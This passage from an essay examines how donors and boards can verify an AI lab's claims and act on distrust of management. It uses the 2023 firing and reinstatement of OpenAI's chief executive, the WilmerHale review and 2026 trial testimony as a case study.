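Suppose a lab promised a donor that outside testers would have at least 30 days with the final version of every model. On 1 March a tester tells the donor that they had only 12 days with the latest model. On 3 March the chief executive writes that testing was "as rigorous as ever". The donor could then take these steps.

1. Write down the sign and the reassurance on the day each arrives, with the date, the source and the exact words. Keep what the donor saw separate from what the donor inferred. Management's lawyers may later use the record to prove early suspicion, as OpenAI's used Musk's own words. But the donor would be suspicious anyway, and without a record could not prove what management said.
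2. Ask for one specific document or kind of access by a deadline, such as the dates on which the testers' accounts opened and closed, within ten business days. A question like "Are you still committed to testing?" only invites another reassurance.
3. Compare the answer with the baseline, using the original wording. The lab might show that testers had 25 more days with an earlier version. That would not meet a promise about the final version, though it makes the breach less serious.
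4. Find a second source that didn't get its information from management, such as the testers' dated report, an auditor or the staff channel. Two executives who prepared their answers together count as one source.
5. Ask a lawyer for the earliest date on which a court could say the donor was on notice. It may be well before 1 March if, for instance, the donor complained about shorter testing last year. Count the deadline from that date.
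6. Ask for a tolling agreement, with a short deadline for signing it.
7. Escalate or file. The donor could go to the full board, the attorney general or a regulator, or withhold the next payment. If the legal deadline is close and nobody has signed, the donor should sue, provided a lawyer thinks there is a claim.

Most inquiries should end at the third step, with a satisfactory document. If an old warning sign turns up, the fifth and sixth steps should come first. If lives are at risk, the donor should go straight to the authorities. As with a report from staff, the donor should let management answer before reaching a conclusion.

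Wolitzky describes a way to make two informed people more honest. The person seeking information questions them separately and, if their answers differ, does something they both dislike. An overseer could announce that a full audit will follow if the chief executive and the head of safety give different figures. Each has a reason to tell the truth if they expect the other to, but the method fails if the two agree on a story beforehand.

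### November 2023: what OpenAI's directors say they were not told

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman for a lack of candour, which was one of the most drastic steps any overseer could take. Most of the directors were independent, and according to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity. The episode is therefore a good test of how to act on distrust, although the directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty with them and not directly about mission drift.

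Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified in May 2026 that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust among top executives* reported that Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board at the time, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral, but her account matches Toner's on this point. However, few people expected ChatGPT to become so important, and management may have considered it a minor release.

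Toner had made a broader accusation in 2024, that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She said the board took so long to act because he always had a convenient excuse that played down its concerns.

An overseer who accepts each excuse and then forgets the incident will never act. Suppose the directors began with a 20% chance that Altman was misleading them, and each incident was 1.5 times as likely if he was misleading them as if he wasn't. One incident would raise the chance to only 27%, but five independent ones would raise it to 65%. If all five came from one innocent cause, such as a disorganised company that forgot to brief its directors, they might raise it little more than a single incident would.

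Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified by video that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described resistance to oversight, lies and repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour, and said that the nonprofit structure needed leaders who kept the board informed. Her account is roughly what *A Theory of Friendly Boards* would predict for an independent board with no other source of information, though her testimony can't show that the board's independence led to the behaviour she described.

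Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if this was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid Schizer at least $300,000 as an expert, and he did not confirm the allegation. But the principle seems right, because a director who tolerates false answers whenever no harm results won't have reliable answers when something goes wrong.

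### How the board gathered its evidence and lost in five days

Ilya Sutskever testified that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, he spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he compiled it into a 52-page document. He had also discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time".

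After its long preparation, the board published only a general complaint about Altman's candour and almost none of its evidence. Murati, whom it named interim chief executive, shared that complaint. She testified that Altman had deceived her, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her describing him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But the board failed to win her over. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to stay, fearing that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

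Altman was back within five days. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, wrote in Fortune that Microsoft and 700 employees had reversed the decision. Microsoft had prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, so employees could threaten to leave at little risk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's return and testified that Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Meanwhile, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. That may have been a reasonable way to protect the mission, but it also suggests that they had no firm plan for running OpenAI without Altman. Sutskever said he regretted taking part in the board's actions and voted to reinstate Altman.

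### What the law firm's review concluded

The deal that brought Altman back created a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who had sat on the old one. Altman and Taylor told staff that the board would commission an independent review. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people.

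According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's March 2024 report, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. Toner had likewise told The Wall Street Journal in December that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) recounted. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had moved on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns.

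The new directors then expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. They also created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, tightened the conflict of interest policy and set up a committee on the mission.

Both sides can find support in these conclusions. WilmerHale confirmed that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman, but the summary includes no finding on whether he had been candid. Conduct can also justify removing a CEO without requiring it. Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Altman conceded that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

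The review was more thorough than anything the old board had done, but it had some of the weaknesses of an audit that management can steer. The two directors who oversaw it had joined as part of the deal to reinstate Altman, and a finding that he had to be removed would have undone that deal. OpenAI didn't publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check whether the summary is fair. The conclusions that favoured the old board are more persuasive because the new directors had less to gain from them.

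### What the 2026 testimony added

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Lying under oath is a crime, so their testimony is better evidence than an interview. Sutskever also had a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, since he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion. However, he now runs a rival company.

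Even so, the four accounts aren't independent. Sutskever wrote his document for the directors and had talked with Murati about removing Altman, so part of what each believed probably came from the others. Firsthand observations, such as the directors' discovery of ChatGPT on social media, are stronger evidence.

Altman denied the accusations, and the jurors did not have to decide who was right. He told them, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed the conflict partly on "misunderstandings", Wang reports. He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessman and described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal". When Molo listed the four witnesses, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

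Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes of PBS News Hour that OpenAI's big investors and current directors all back Altman, and added that they are "all making a lot of money". Their support is good evidence that he runs the business well, but weak evidence that he was candid with the old board, because investors in a company growing this fast would probably support its chief executive either way.

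### What the board could have done differently

The old directors did some of what an overseer should do. They had a written record and heard from several senior people. But their announcement called their work a "deliberative review process", while WilmerHale found that they hadn't made a full inquiry. Both descriptions could be accurate, because directors can spend a year carefully collecting evidence from an executive's critics and still not investigate fully. Without Altman's answers, the board couldn't tell which incidents had an innocent explanation, and it couldn't tell the staff that it had heard his side.

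The board could have hired an outside law firm before it dismissed Altman, instead of leaving its successors to hire one afterwards. It could have asked him for specific documents, such as the safety review for each release, and required him to certify in writing that the board had received them. The directors would have learned something about safety if he had complied, and a refusal or false answer would have given them a dated record to show Murati, the staff and Microsoft. These steps would have done much less damage than a dismissal if the suspicions had been wrong.

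They would have given Altman time to organise his supporters, which is a serious objection when the chief executive is more popular than the board. The directors could have reduced that risk by starting with documents held by other people and agreeing on a successor before they confronted him. They might still have lost, because many employees held equity, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and even complete proof that Altman had misled the board would not have made the staff want to work for anyone else.
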